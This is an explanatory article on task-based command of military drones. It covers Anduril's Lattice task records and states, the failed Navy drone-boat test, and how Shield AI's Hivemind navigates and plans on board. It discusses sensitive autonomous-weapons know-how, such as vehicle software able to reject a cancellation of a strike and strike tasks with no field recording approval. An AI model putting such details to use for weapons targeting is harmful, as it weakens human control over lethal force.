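# Assigning tasks instead of piloting in fielded military drone software

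## From steering a drone to giving it a task

A military drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft but sometimes a boat or a ground robot, that an operator directs from a distance. Traditionally, an operator handles one vehicle, and a large drone can need more than one person. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) noted in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that the American Predator and Shadow each needed a crew of two. Companies now sell software meant to let one operator direct several vehicles. The operator gives a vehicle or a group a task, which is an order stating what to achieve, such as searching an area or reaching a point. The software then works out the route, the timing or the division of work.

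The American arms company Anduril sells Lattice, software for assigning tasks to drones. Shield AI, also American, sells Hivemind, and the Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that coordinates groups of drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from technology companies, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator" that would turn a commander's spoken or typed order into instructions for many vehicles (DIU, 2026). The Department of War said on 19 November that the effort had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), though the department still describes it as a software development programme.

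### Why armed forces want it

Drones can be built faster than pilots can be trained. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign-policy centre at the London School of Economics, expects Ukraine to produce seven million drones in 2026. Robert Tollast writes in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that Ukraine trained 5,000 people in 2025. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because many drones fly only once and a single pilot uses a great many of them, but every drone in the air still needs someone at the controls. LSE IDEAS also cites an estimate that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot. Richard Drake, who argues for one-to-many control in RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms*, says an operator of a remotely piloted weapon needs three to four weeks of training. Soldiers in Ukraine learn to use drones with some autonomous functions in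 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

The second reason is jamming, radio interference that cuts a vehicle's control link or its satellite navigation. CSIS estimates that drones that navigate by themselves reach their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones under constant manual control. Some of the people interviewed make these systems, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Drones can also avoid jamming without autonomy if they are controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. However,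 they still need pilots, so they don't ease the pilot shortage.

Pilots also spend time flying to the target. A Ukrainian heavy bomber drone may have to fly 35 to 60 kilometres, which takes over 25 minutes each way, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. The pilot's skill matters for only a few minutes of the flight. Automation does not always save labour. In the same article, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis brigade warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots takes more people.

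### Four ways to direct a vehicle

Suppose a unit has three small drones and wants to watch three road junctions.

To steer a drone, the operator watches its live video and moves control sticks. A small drone flown this way is called a first-person view (FPV) drone. Each junction needs its own operator, who finds the way there, picks a spot with a clear view and keeps the drone over it. The software only keeps the drone stable. If the radio link drops, the drone briefly continues to follow the last stick movements it received, then responds in the way its owner chose beforehand. The *Safety* page of the manual for PX4, a widely available open-source autopilot, lists the options: ignore the loss, hold position, fly home, land, or stop the motors. If the drone itself is lost, its junction goes unwatched until the operator flies out another one.

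A **waypoint** is a point on a map that the operator enters in advance for the vehicle to pass through. One person can now prepare all three flights, each with a series of waypoints leading to a junction and a command to hover there. According to PX4's *Mission Mode (Multicopter)*, the autopilot flies straight from one waypoint to the next and does no other path planning, so the drone will detour around a hill only if the operator has entered waypoints for that route.

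Losing the control link matters much less when a drone is flying waypoints than when a pilot is steering it. The owner can set PX4 to ignore the loss and continue the flight. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, can instead jump to a waypoint that the operator chose for this situation, according to its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*. Losing satellite navigation is worse, because the drone cannot follow the plan without some other estimate of its position. If no pilot is available to take over, PX4 usually lands the drone. If one of the three drones is shot down, the other two finish their own plans without going to its junction, which neither plan includes.

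**A task for one vehicle.** The operator marks a junction and orders a drone to observe it. Anduril's *Listen for tasks*, a guide for programmers, gives "Monitor" and "Investigate" as examples of such orders. The operator still decides which drone goes where and sends each one a separate order. Software chooses the route and viewing position, and changes them if, for example, smoke drifts across the road. If the link drops, a drone that plans on board can continue, but nobody sees the junction until the link returns.

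Assigning tasks can also mislead an operator in a way that piloting with sticks never does, because the map may show a drone at work when it has been out of contact for ten minutes. The Pentagon's guidance to companies in the orchestrator contest requires a realistic display of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). If a drone is lost, its task fails, and the operator has to notice and send a replacement.

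**A task for a group.** The operator sends one order, to watch all three junctions. The software also handles task allocation, deciding which drone does which part of the work. If a drone is lost, the software can divide the work again, perhaps by having one of the two remaining drones fly back and forth between two junctions. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) summarises interviews in which Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive, describes this sort of adjustment. It depends on a second set of radio links, between the drones themselves. The drones can keep sharing the work if they lose contact only with the operator, but if they lose contact with one another, they can at best continue with the parts they were last assigned, and none of them will detect that another has been lost.

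### Six parts of a mission

Few real flights use only one of these methods from beginning to end. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for a group of drones and keeps them from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS. This part of the flight is close to a group task, but for the last few minutes the operator steers each drone by hand.

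Asking which parts of a mission the software performs is therefore more informative. Engineers have long divided the work this way. The American study *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) set separate levels of autonomy for allocation, route planning, image analysis and weapon control. Missions that may end in an attack need a slightly finer division. In the table, the unit at the junctions has new orders to destroy any enemy tank that comes through, and some of its drones are now one-way attack drones, which are destroyed when they hit.

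| Part | What it consists of | At the junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Transit | Getting from the launch point to the area, and back if the drone is reusable | The flight out |
| Search | Looking for objects of interest | Scanning the roads for vehicles |
| Task allocation | Deciding which vehicle does which part of the work | Which drone watches which road, and which one attacks |
| Target selection | Picking out one object as the thing to attack | Singling out a tank in a column of lorries |
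| Strike approval | A person's decision that this particular target may be attacked | An officer looks at the image and permits the attack |
| Final approach | Steering the weapon through the last part of its flight | The last few hundred metres to the tank |

An armed force can hand any one of these to software and leave the rest to the pilot. The Ukrainian multi-drone system flies the transit and leaves the final approach to the pilot. The first product from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, was terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight to a target already chosen. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that this was already in serial production, and lists the later steps on the company's roadmap as bombing, "search and destroy", navigation without GPS, and take-off and landing. CSIS found that companies across Ukrainian industry sell recognition, navigation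 and terminal guidance as separate modules, and that the resulting drones do not typically find, select and attack a target by themselves.

Target selection and strike approval are easily confused, and a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026 shows why they should be distinguished. One leader drone and three one-way attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, which would mean that software selected the targets. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated them. By that account, the software only arranged and carried out the attack.

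Approval can also come before anyone has seen a target. Kryzhanivska reports Kupriienko's example of ten drones ordered to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment inside a set area. In this example, the person who assigns the task is responsible for there being no civilians in the area. That person approves the area and the type of target, but nobody approves the specific target, so there is no longer strike approval in the strict sense.

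### Three layers of software

Cummings and colleagues described drone control as three nested loops. The innermost keeps the aircraft in stable flight, the middle one handles navigation, including routes, timing and no-fly zones, and the outermost manages the mission and the sensors or weapons on board. When an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail with it. An operator who has to fly by hand therefore has little attention left for the mission, and the paper links numerous Predator crashes to operators who prioritized the loops wrongly.

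The products on sale today fall into three layers that roughly match the loops. The bottom layer is the autopilot, such as PX4 or ArduPilot, which keeps the vehicle stable and follows waypoints but does not change the plan.

Mission autonomy software sits above the autopilot, usually on the vehicle, and turns a task into movements, which it revises as conditions change. Hivemind mainly occupies this layer. Shield AI's *World's Best AI Pilot*, the company's own account, describes a computer that builds a map from the aircraft's sensors and then tells the aircraft or its autopilot where to go, without needing GPS, waypoints or communications. Swarmer's software also belongs mainly in this layer and specialises in task allocation, while The Fourth Law's terminal guidance covers a small part of it. Ukrainian multi-drone control is harder to place because it calculates routes, which an autopilot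 does not do, but the ministry mentions no replanning once the drones are on their way.

The top layer is the battle-management platform, which combines sensor reports into one picture and sends tasks to vehicles and weapons. Lattice mainly belongs to this layer. Anduril's *Tasks overview* describes a service that passes tasks to "taskable agents" and tracks their progress. An agent can be a vehicle, a group, another piece of software or a person. The Pentagon's orchestrator would work at about the same level, between the commander and the fleet.

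In 2007 Cummings and colleagues said that automation could not, in general, do the reasoning of the outermost loop. Software that accepts a task takes over some of that reasoning, but how much varies considerably between products.

The layers can come from different suppliers. In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, the US Air Force's effort to build uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, Anduril makes one of the aircraft and its competitor Shield AI supplies that aircraft's mission autonomy software. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as proof that mission software can be separated from particular hardware. The aircraft maker still has to integrate the mission software with the flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software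 Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

### Four grades of evidence

Software is fielded when units have it for use in operations. Much of the public information about this software comes from the companies that sell it, so it matters who vouches for a claim and what they vouch for.

Kryzhanivska passes on a *company statement*, which rests on the seller's word, that Swarmer's technology has flown more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. The figure is not broken down by which of the six parts the software performed or how many drones took part in each mission. Tollast, writing for RUSI, judged in 2026 that swarms had not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Both claims can be true if most of the missions involved something simpler than a swarm.

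At a *demonstration* (a test that outsiders watch) near Usk in Wales on 28 April 2026, a consortium led by Applied Intuition UK flew eight drones as a swarm for the British defence ministry and the press. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reported that each drone had its own human pilot, which the company called a safety requirement for the day. The larger fixed-wing drones in the scenario did not fly. The event is fair evidence that the software worked on a test range, but no evidence that one person could run eight drones in a war.

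A *press report of combat use* is a journalist's or analyst's claim that a particular unit has used the software in operations. Euromaidan Press, drawing on the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reported that the bomber unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five drones to one pilot, who connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. This is much stronger evidence than a sales figure because it names the unit and describes the procedure. The article does not give the number of raids flown this way or how often all five drones took part.

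*Official confirmation* means that an armed force or defence ministry says publicly that its units use the software. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence did so on 6 November 2026, when it named the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion as one of the first to use multi-drone control systematically to carry supplies. This is good evidence that the software is in use. The ministry also said that the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but that claim deserves more caution because the ministry gave no starting number and is itself working to spread the technology.

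## How Anduril's Lattice sends tasks to vehicles

Lattice grew out of Anduril's Sentry towers, which watch an area with cameras and other sensors. Each tower analyses its own data and picks out possible threats without waiting for an operator. According to Anduril's *Principles*, the company kept this approach as it added products and linked those products through a common backbone. Lattice now gives everyone on a network the same map of friendly vehicles and detected objects, and carries orders to those vehicles.

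Other companies can connect their own vehicles and sensors to Lattice. Anduril publishes a manual for those companies' programmers that details what a task contains and what happens after an operator sends it. The manual describes how the system should behave, but a US Navy test in May 2025 went very differently.

### Vehicles and objects on the map

Everything on the map is an *entity*, a data record that can hold details such as position, type and connection status. Anduril's *Entities overview* distinguishes three main kinds. An *asset* is a vehicle or sensor that someone on the network controls. A *track* is something a sensor has detected, such as an aircraft on radar or a person on camera, that friendly forces do not directly control. A *geo-entity* is a point or area drawn on the map, such as a zone where vehicles may operate.

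Each moving entity has an expiry time, after which Lattice deletes it. In the sample code in Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, a drone republishes its record every five seconds and sets the expiry one minute ahead, so a drone that stops reporting disappears from the map after about a minute. Whoever connects the drone chooses how far ahead to set the expiry. Lattice accepts anything under 30 days, so a poorly chosen setting could leave a lost drone on the map for weeks.

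An asset's record also includes a catalogue of the types of task it can perform. Lattice will not send a drone a task whose type is missing from its catalogue, according to Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*. Anduril notes that operators can edit the catalogue. This would let a unit remove attack tasks from a drone it wants to use only for observation.

### What a task contains

A task is also a record. It contains a plain-language description, a detailed specification, the names of whoever created it and whoever last changed it, and usually an assignee, which is the vehicle, team or person meant to carry it out. Two counters go up whenever someone changes the task or the vehicle reports progress, so software can tell an old report from a new one.

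The specification depends on the type of task. For "Investigate", it includes an objective, which is either an entity on the map or a point with a latitude, longitude and altitude. The operator can add a speed, a distance and angle to keep from the objective, and a time at which the task expires. The specification has no field for a route, because the vehicle's software has to work one out.

Anduril uses the word "task" more loosely than this. Its "Transit" task is a list of waypoints, much like the flight plans that ordinary autopilots have followed for years, and "GimbalPoint" only turns a camera. A drone maker can therefore truthfully advertise that its product accepts Lattice tasks even if the drone does no planning.

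Some task types are for groups of vehicles. "AreaSearch" lists the vehicles taking part, any earlier information about where to look, and zones the vehicles must stay inside or avoid. It has no field for which vehicle searches which part of the area, so either the operator splits the search into separate tasks or other software assigns the parts to vehicles.

A "Strike" task names the target and the weapons to use, and can set the time of impact and the direction of approach. None of its listed fields records approval of the strike. The task records who created it, but that is a weaker safeguard because the creator can be a program. In one of Anduril's *Sample apps*, a harmless teaching example, software does an operator's usual job by automatically sending a vehicle to orbit an object of interest that appears on the map. An armed force that wants a person to approve each strike has to build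 that step into its procedures or other software.

### Following one task

Suppose a radar detects a small unidentified aircraft, and an operator wants a drone to inspect it. The radar has published the aircraft as a track. A suitable drone is already on the map as an asset, with "Investigate" in its task catalogue.

The operator clicks on the drone, opens its list of tasks, chooses "Investigate", selects the track and presses "Execute Task". Anduril's *Update tasks* shows the same sequence for a task called "Follow". The operator therefore allocates the task by choosing the drone. Lattice then creates a record of the task, names the drone as assignee and sends the task over a connection that the drone's software keeps open.

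The task then passes through a series of states. Anduril's *Task*, an older reference page, defines the early ones, and the current manual adds the rest.

| State | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The record exists | The operator has pressed the button |
| Sent | Lattice has sent the task but has no receipt | The order is on its way |
| Machine receipt | Some system on the vehicle has responded | A computer on the drone has the message |
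| Acknowledged | The system that will do the work has the task | The drone's mission software has the message |
| Will comply | The vehicle's software confirms that it intends to do the task | The drone is able to go |
| Executing | The vehicle has begun | The drone flies towards the aircraft |
| Done, OK | The vehicle's software reports success | The drone has had its look |
| Done, not OK | The task ended without success | The drone turned back, for instance |

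From "machine receipt" onwards, the drone sends the reports, and their accuracy depends on the code its maker wrote. Anduril's sample program reports "executing" as soon as a task arrives, skipping the three states before it. That is fine for a classroom exercise, but in the field it would hide whether a drone had set off or had only received its order.

The aircraft will probably move during the drone's flight. A task can carry a copy of the track's record, but Lattice does not update that copy once the task is under way. The drone will fly to the aircraft's old position unless its software keeps requesting the latest position from Lattice or finds the aircraft with the drone's own sensors.

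The task ends when the drone's software registers the objective as met, or when the operator asks it to finish. A status of "Done, OK" might mean only that the drone reached the chosen distance and pointed its camera the right way, so somebody still has to look at the pictures and identify the aircraft in them.

### Refusals and lost links

If the aircraft is flying higher than the drone can climb, the drone's software should detect this before starting and can then reject the task. The task goes straight to "done, not OK" with an error code and, ideally, an explanation. Both "done" states are final, and Lattice's basic tasking service does not reassign the job automatically, so the operator has to create a new task for a different drone.

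A vehicle can also reject an order to stop. If the operator learns that the aircraft is friendly before Lattice has sent the task, the operator can cancel it immediately. After that, Lattice forwards the cancellation request to the drone, whose software accepts or rejects it, according to Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*. If the software rejects it, the task stays at "executing" with an error, which in Anduril's example reads "Task is already active, and cannot be cancelled." A rejection would be a nuisance on a reconnaissance flight but far more serious in a strike. Under the manual, each vehicle's maker decides when it is too late to call off an attack.

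The effect of a lost link depends on when it happens. If the drone's software is not listening when the operator submits a task, the task fails to send. If Lattice sends the task but receives no response, it eventually records a timeout.

A connection that has failed undetected is harder to deal with. Anduril warns that a drone can miss a task entirely because Lattice does not wait for confirmation when delivering it. To help detect lost connections, Lattice sends a small message called a *heartbeat* at regular intervals. If one does not arrive, the drone's software should assume that it has lost the connection and open a new one. The standard interval is 30 seconds and the shortest is one second, but with one of the two connection methods, Lattice sends no heartbeats unless the programmer requests them.

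If the link fails in mid-flight, Lattice has only the last state the drone reported, so the task can still show as "executing" after the drone has crashed. A request to cancel cannot reach the drone. With the timing in Anduril's sample code, the drone would disappear from the map after a minute, which might be the operator's first sign of a problem. The drone's onboard software determines whether it completes its flight without the link.

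### Lattice for Mission Autonomy

In May 2023, Anduril launched Lattice for Mission Autonomy, software it claimed would let one operator run many different uncrewed systems as a team. The original Lattice is a battle-management platform. Lattice for Mission Autonomy belongs to the layer below and is also meant to coordinate the vehicles that carry out an order. Anduril has put it on the YFQ-44A, its uncrewed fighter.

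Announcements about "Lattice" are easy to misread because the two products share the name. An armed force can buy the map and the tasking service but use another company's software to drive the vehicles. ASDNews' *Anduril & Overland AI* (2025) describes a demonstration of this arrangement. An Anduril Ghost-X drone spotted enemy drones approaching, and an operator ordered two ground vehicles called ULTRAs to drive up nearby hills, where their sensors could follow the drones. The vehicles drove themselves up using Overland AI's software.

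One person did assign tasks here instead of driving, but with two vehicles and in a scenario the companies chose. The published account is also promotional. This evidence supports a much smaller claim than the one Anduril made in 2023.

The Pentagon created an opportunity to test the larger claim with Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within two years. In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototype software for what it called Autonomous Collaborative Teaming. The software was supposed to coordinate hundreds or thousands of vehicles of different kinds, in the air and at sea.

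Replicator missed its target of thousands of vehicles by August 2025, and the Pentagon moved the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In January 2026, the Pentagon launched the orchestrator contest for something very similar to the three prototypes, which it would have had little reason to do if one of them had already done the job. Anduril's selection shows that officials thought its approach was worth paying to develop, but not that any unit received the resulting software.

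### Where armed forces use Lattice

Lattice's oldest use is in surveillance towers. US Customs and Border Protection has Sentry towers along the border, where Lattice detects people and vehicles and alerts agents. The towers are fixed, so this use does not involve sending tasks to vehicles.

Counter-drone defence is now Lattice's most prominent military use. In November 2025 the US Army chose Lattice as its counter-drone fire-control software, which follows incoming drones with sensors and directs weapons against them, according to press reports collected in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025). Less than six months later, an exercise in Lithuania connected more than 30 sensors and weapons through Lattice and ended with live interceptions, the Columbus Free Press reported in an article critical of the programme. The Army assessed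 12 of those systems. Most of this work is directing sensors and weapons. Sending an interceptor drone counts as tasking a moving vehicle, but the flight is short and other sensors are already following the target.

The Army is also using Lattice in its command systems, mainly to move data. A team led by Anduril is building a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, which is supposed to give commanders maps, messages and applications on one network. The Pentagon's digital and AI office signed a production agreement for a "data mesh" based on Lattice, which lets government and company systems share information even far from a headquarters, according to ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement* (2024). The same connections could carry tasks to vehicles, but neither project depends on that use.

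Public evidence of Lattice directing moving vehicles comes mostly from exercises. Inside Defense reported Anduril's announcement that Lattice was the main software for integrating uncrewed boats, aircraft and submarines in a Navy exercise off Southern California in March 2024. At a 2026 event in Rhode Island, the company showed a 30-foot uncrewed boat connected to Lattice, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Pitches Lattice For Port Defense, Demonstrates Sea Integration At BlueTide*.

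Lattice can connect to a vehicle without giving it orders. Seapower (2026) describes Lanternfish, an exercise with Australian, British and American underwater technology, in which sonar detected underwater drones and Lattice passed their positions to a Navy system. Navy operators could then watch everything moving in the area.

### The Navy drone-boat test

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice for their autonomy. In November, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that boats had rejected their inputs and automatically gone idle, endangering other vessels, according to an extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning. More than a dozen boats stopped, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with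 Military Tech Glitches*, which summarised the Journal's report.

Stopping is often sensible when a boat receives an instruction it cannot follow, but it works less well when many boats stop at once during an exercise. One operator can direct 30 boats from a single screen, but towing them home required a lot of Navy labour that the software was supposed to save.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report that the Journal saw, four sailors accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and described continuous security and safety violations. They wrote that there would be "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration.

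The report is strong evidence of what happened, because it comes from the people who had to deal with it, but weaker evidence of the cause. The sailors' demand points to how Anduril had set up its software for the test, but the published accounts do not identify the underlying fault. It could have been in Lattice itself, its settings, or its connection to the boats' own controls.

Anduril replied to this and other critical reports with an essay called "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built", which the newsletter Defense Tech Signals described as meant to reassure. The newsletter argued that failed tests are part of the process. That is a reasonable defence of testing in general, but it does not address the sailors' complaint that the company had given them bad guidance.

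Other accidents from the same period are easy to confuse with this one. In a test off California that summer, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The boats were made by Saronic and BlackSea. Jeans, who broke the story for Reuters, does not connect the collision with Lattice. Chomsky recounts in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests and that a Ghost X helicopter drone fell to the ground during Army training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril blamed the Ghost X crash on a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the problem, according to DroneXL (2025). The Altius and Ghost X crashes raise questions about Anduril's aircraft, but they are not evidence of a fault in Lattice's tasking.

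### The Army's security memo

Reuters (2025) reported on 3 October that an internal Army memo, dated 5 September, had rated the Army's command prototype "very high risk" because of security problems. The memo warned that the Army could not control which users saw which data, see what those users were doing, or confirm that the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their clearance. The prototype also ran applications from other suppliers that the Army had not yet checked, and one of them had 25 serious flaws.

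Such weaknesses would matter even more in a system that sends orders to vehicles. Each Lattice task names the person or program that created it, but that name is unreliable if an intruder can use someone else's account and nobody records what users do.

The memo described a prototype with parts from several companies, so its criticisms can't all be attributed to Lattice. The missing access controls and activity records were problems with the whole system, which Anduril was responsible for as team leader. The developers of the unchecked applications were responsible for the flaws in them. Palantir, another team member, said the Army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot.

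The Army broadly supported Anduril on that point. Officials said in October that they had dealt with the critical deficiencies in the weeks after the memo, and that the review was meant to find such problems early. They were speaking about their own programme, but they had also written the original warning, so their account carries more weight than the company's.

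## How Shield AI's Hivemind carries out a task on board

Lattice can deliver a task to a vehicle, but software on the vehicle still has to work out how to perform it. Shield AI sells Hivemind for this purpose and calls it an "AI pilot". Shield AI (2026) defines Hivemind as software that takes on the role of a human pilot or operator, including finding a way round a no-fly zone and responding to unexpected events.

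The term "AI pilot" covers very different products. Newdick (2026), in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability*, reports that Shield AI has fitted AI pilots to 28 types of vehicle, from an uncrewed fighter to one-way attack drones in Ukraine that cost about $8,000 each, including about $1,000 for the AI pilot. A $1,000 package is unlikely to do everything the fighter's software does, so a buyer has to ask which parts of a mission a particular AI pilot performs.

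### The vehicle, the operator's screen and the workshop

In *Delivering Hivemind*, Burtness (2023) divides the product into software that runs on the vehicle, an interface for giving it orders, and tools that engineers use to configure and test it. Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise* describes the version that other companies can build on and gives each part its own name.

| Where it is used | Name | What it does |
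|---|---|---|
| On the vehicle | EdgeOS | Runs the other programs on the vehicle's computer |
| On the vehicle | Pilot | Supplies ready-made software for sensing, planning and teamwork |
| Between operator and vehicle | Commander | Carries orders and reports between a command system and Pilot |
| In the workshop | Forge | Lets engineers design, test and analyse an AI pilot |

Commander mainly converts messages so that a Hivemind vehicle can work with the customer's existing command system. According to Shield AI's *Tools that keep human intent at the center of autonomous execution*, it also includes a mission planner and an operator's screen, but the company offers these as reference tools for simulation and early flight tests. In the field, a soldier would therefore probably assign tasks on another company's screen, and that company would partly determine how a task is worded and what warnings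 appear when it fails.

Burtness writes that the vehicles can work without human input, but that people still have to provide the intent and can always give a vehicle a new task. However, people can only assign a new task while the communications link to the vehicle is working.

### From sensor readings to a flight path

Suppose a drone must search a stretch of coast for a small grey patrol boat, and jamming has cut off satellite navigation. Hivemind repeats a cycle that Shield AI calls perception, cognition and action. The drone builds a picture of its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it. Burtness says the cycle runs hundreds of times per second.

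The cycle begins with the sensors. Shield AI's *The Critical Role of Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a sensor manager that puts readings from cameras, radar and other instruments into standard formats. The rest of the software can then work in much the same way on aircraft with different equipment.

Next, the drone has to estimate its own position. Motion sensors measure its acceleration and rotation, and software can use these measurements to calculate how far it has travelled, but small errors add up. Many navigation systems correct them with a *Kalman filter*, which keeps a running estimate and adjusts it with each new reading. Hivemind uses a *factor-graph optimiser*, which Shield AI originally developed for its small Nova 2 quadcopter. The optimiser treats the drone's positions at many moments as unknowns, and each sensor reading as evidence about one or more of them.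 It then looks for the positions that best fit all the readings, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors and giving more weight to the more precise sensors.

The optimiser can use a new reading to correct old estimates. If the drone flies a loop and passes the same lighthouse twice, but its second estimate of the lighthouse's position is 200 metres from the first, the optimiser can spread the correction over the whole loop. This brings everything the drone has mapped along the way closer to its true position. Over open sea, a camera has few fixed landmarks to match, so the software will have less data for these corrections.

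Other parts of the software detect and track objects. A detector finds a boat in the camera image and may also identify its type. A tracker then combines sightings from different sensors over time, so that a boat seen by both radar and camera appears only once on the map. The map also contains zones people set for the mission, including civilian airspace and areas where weapons may be used. Hivemind aircraft flying together can share one map if they can exchange data.

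Shield AI's *The ultimate autonomy catalog* lists three kinds of planning. It does not define them, but the terms have fairly standard meanings in robotics. *Task planning* breaks the order into steps, such as flying to the coast, searching it and following the boat. *Behaviour planning* picks what to do now, often from a set of prepared behaviours such as "search" or "follow". *Motion planning* calculates a path that the aircraft can fly without entering a forbidden zone.

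If the drone spots a grey boat halfway along the coast, Hivemind can switch from searching to following, plan a new path and keep the camera on the boat.

Hivemind runs on top of the aircraft's own software. Shield AI's *The defining capability of intelligent machines* calls this lower layer "platform autonomy" and describes it as responsible for basic control, the vehicle's health, and avoiding terrain and obstacles. Yet the company's press releases credit Hivemind with avoiding obstacles. The division probably varies between vehicles, which makes it harder to tell whose software is at fault after a crash.

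### Learned and programmed parts

Shield AI discloses only some of how Hivemind carries out a task on board. Engineers train its object detection model on examples instead of writing rules for recognising, say, a boat. The model gives each identification a confidence score. Customers can use Shield AI's detector or another company's. Engineers program position estimation conventionally, using a factor graph that relies on equations relating each sensor's readings to the vehicle's movement.

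It is less clear whether Hivemind's planning is learned. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says Hivemind uses algorithms for planning, mapping and position estimation, and *reinforcement learning* to discover and carry out winning strategies. In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions, usually in simulation, and gradually favours those that score well. Defense Advancement's *Shield AI Joins US Air Force JADC2 Effort* uses nearly the same wording, so both descriptions probably come from the company. They suggest that at least some aircraft fly learned tactics. But Shield AI's catalogue does not mark any of its planning algorithms as learned, and Burtness says only that the company uses artificial intelligence "in key areas".

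Terrill (2026) reports in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* that Hivemind supplied route planning, mission management and communication between aircraft for a project with Honeywell Aerospace, which trained its own model to detect and track targets. In the first demonstration, on 8 July, one aircraft followed a planned route, went round a no-fly zone and returned to base. By 8 October, a scout aircraft could find a target and pass the information to a second aircraft, which flew there and delivered a payload. The six weeks in the title cover only the time to a first autonomous flight, which the companies compared with their own estimate of 54 weeks.

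Mistakes spread from one part to the next, so it matters which parts are learned. If the detector labels a fishing boat as a patrol boat, the planner can work perfectly and still follow the wrong boat for an hour. Shield AI itself warns of this problem and adds that simple automation may hide weak perception, which becomes a serious fault when the software makes more of the decisions.

### Navigation and tasking on the V-BAT

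Shield AI's V-BAT is a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically. Fortune (2025) reported that it passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024, in a war where many American drones had failed. Shield AI's *Hivemind* quotes a Ukrainian V-BAT operator who credits Hivemind with flights deep into Russian-held territory, always without satellite navigation. The company chose the quotation, but together with the tests it is good evidence that the drone can navigate through jamming.

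Navigating through jamming and accepting a task are separate abilities. A drone can follow a list of waypoints without satellite navigation if it has another way to estimate its position, while a drone that accepts an order to search a harbour and plans the search itself can still get lost as soon as someone jams its GPS.

The evidence that V-BATs accept tasks comes mainly from the company. In August 2022, Shield AI planned to deliver three prototype V-BATs with Hivemind within a year (Shield AI, 2022). *Shield AI + Palantir* (Agarwal, 2025) describes how such a drone might be used near the Philippines. In this scenario, an unidentified ship enters a monitored zone, and a special-operations team launches a V-BAT to identify it. Hivemind collects video and sends it to Palantir's software, where operators examine the ship and choose a response. Hivemind then directs uncrewed vehicles to track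 the ship, monitor it or attack it.

This would fully count as tasking. Agarwal, who works for Shield AI, introduces it as a scenario but later calls it a real workflow that the two companies support today with fielded systems. He doesn't name any unit that has used it. The public evidence that the V-BAT can navigate without GPS is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has been tasked this way in operations.

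Agarwal does not give the size of the V-BAT's crew either. That number would be of limited help, because people have to launch, recover and maintain the drone and watch its video whether it flies waypoints or plans its own search. Knowing whether the same crew could run a second V-BAT at the same time would be more informative.

### Two jets over the Pacific

The best-documented test of Hivemind with several vehicles took place on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. Hivemind flew two BQM-177As, fast uncrewed jets that the US Navy normally uses as flying targets. According to the Navy's account, NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft*, a virtual F/A-18 fighter led the mission and directed the jets to defend certain patrol positions. The jets manoeuvred to defend those areas when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to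 enter them.

The task was therefore to defend a place, and Hivemind had to work out how to fly in response to the opponents, which goes well beyond following waypoints. It is less clear whether the F/A-18 gave each jet its own position or the jets divided the positions between themselves. Shield AI calls the jets' behaviour "coordinated", which would fit either arrangement.

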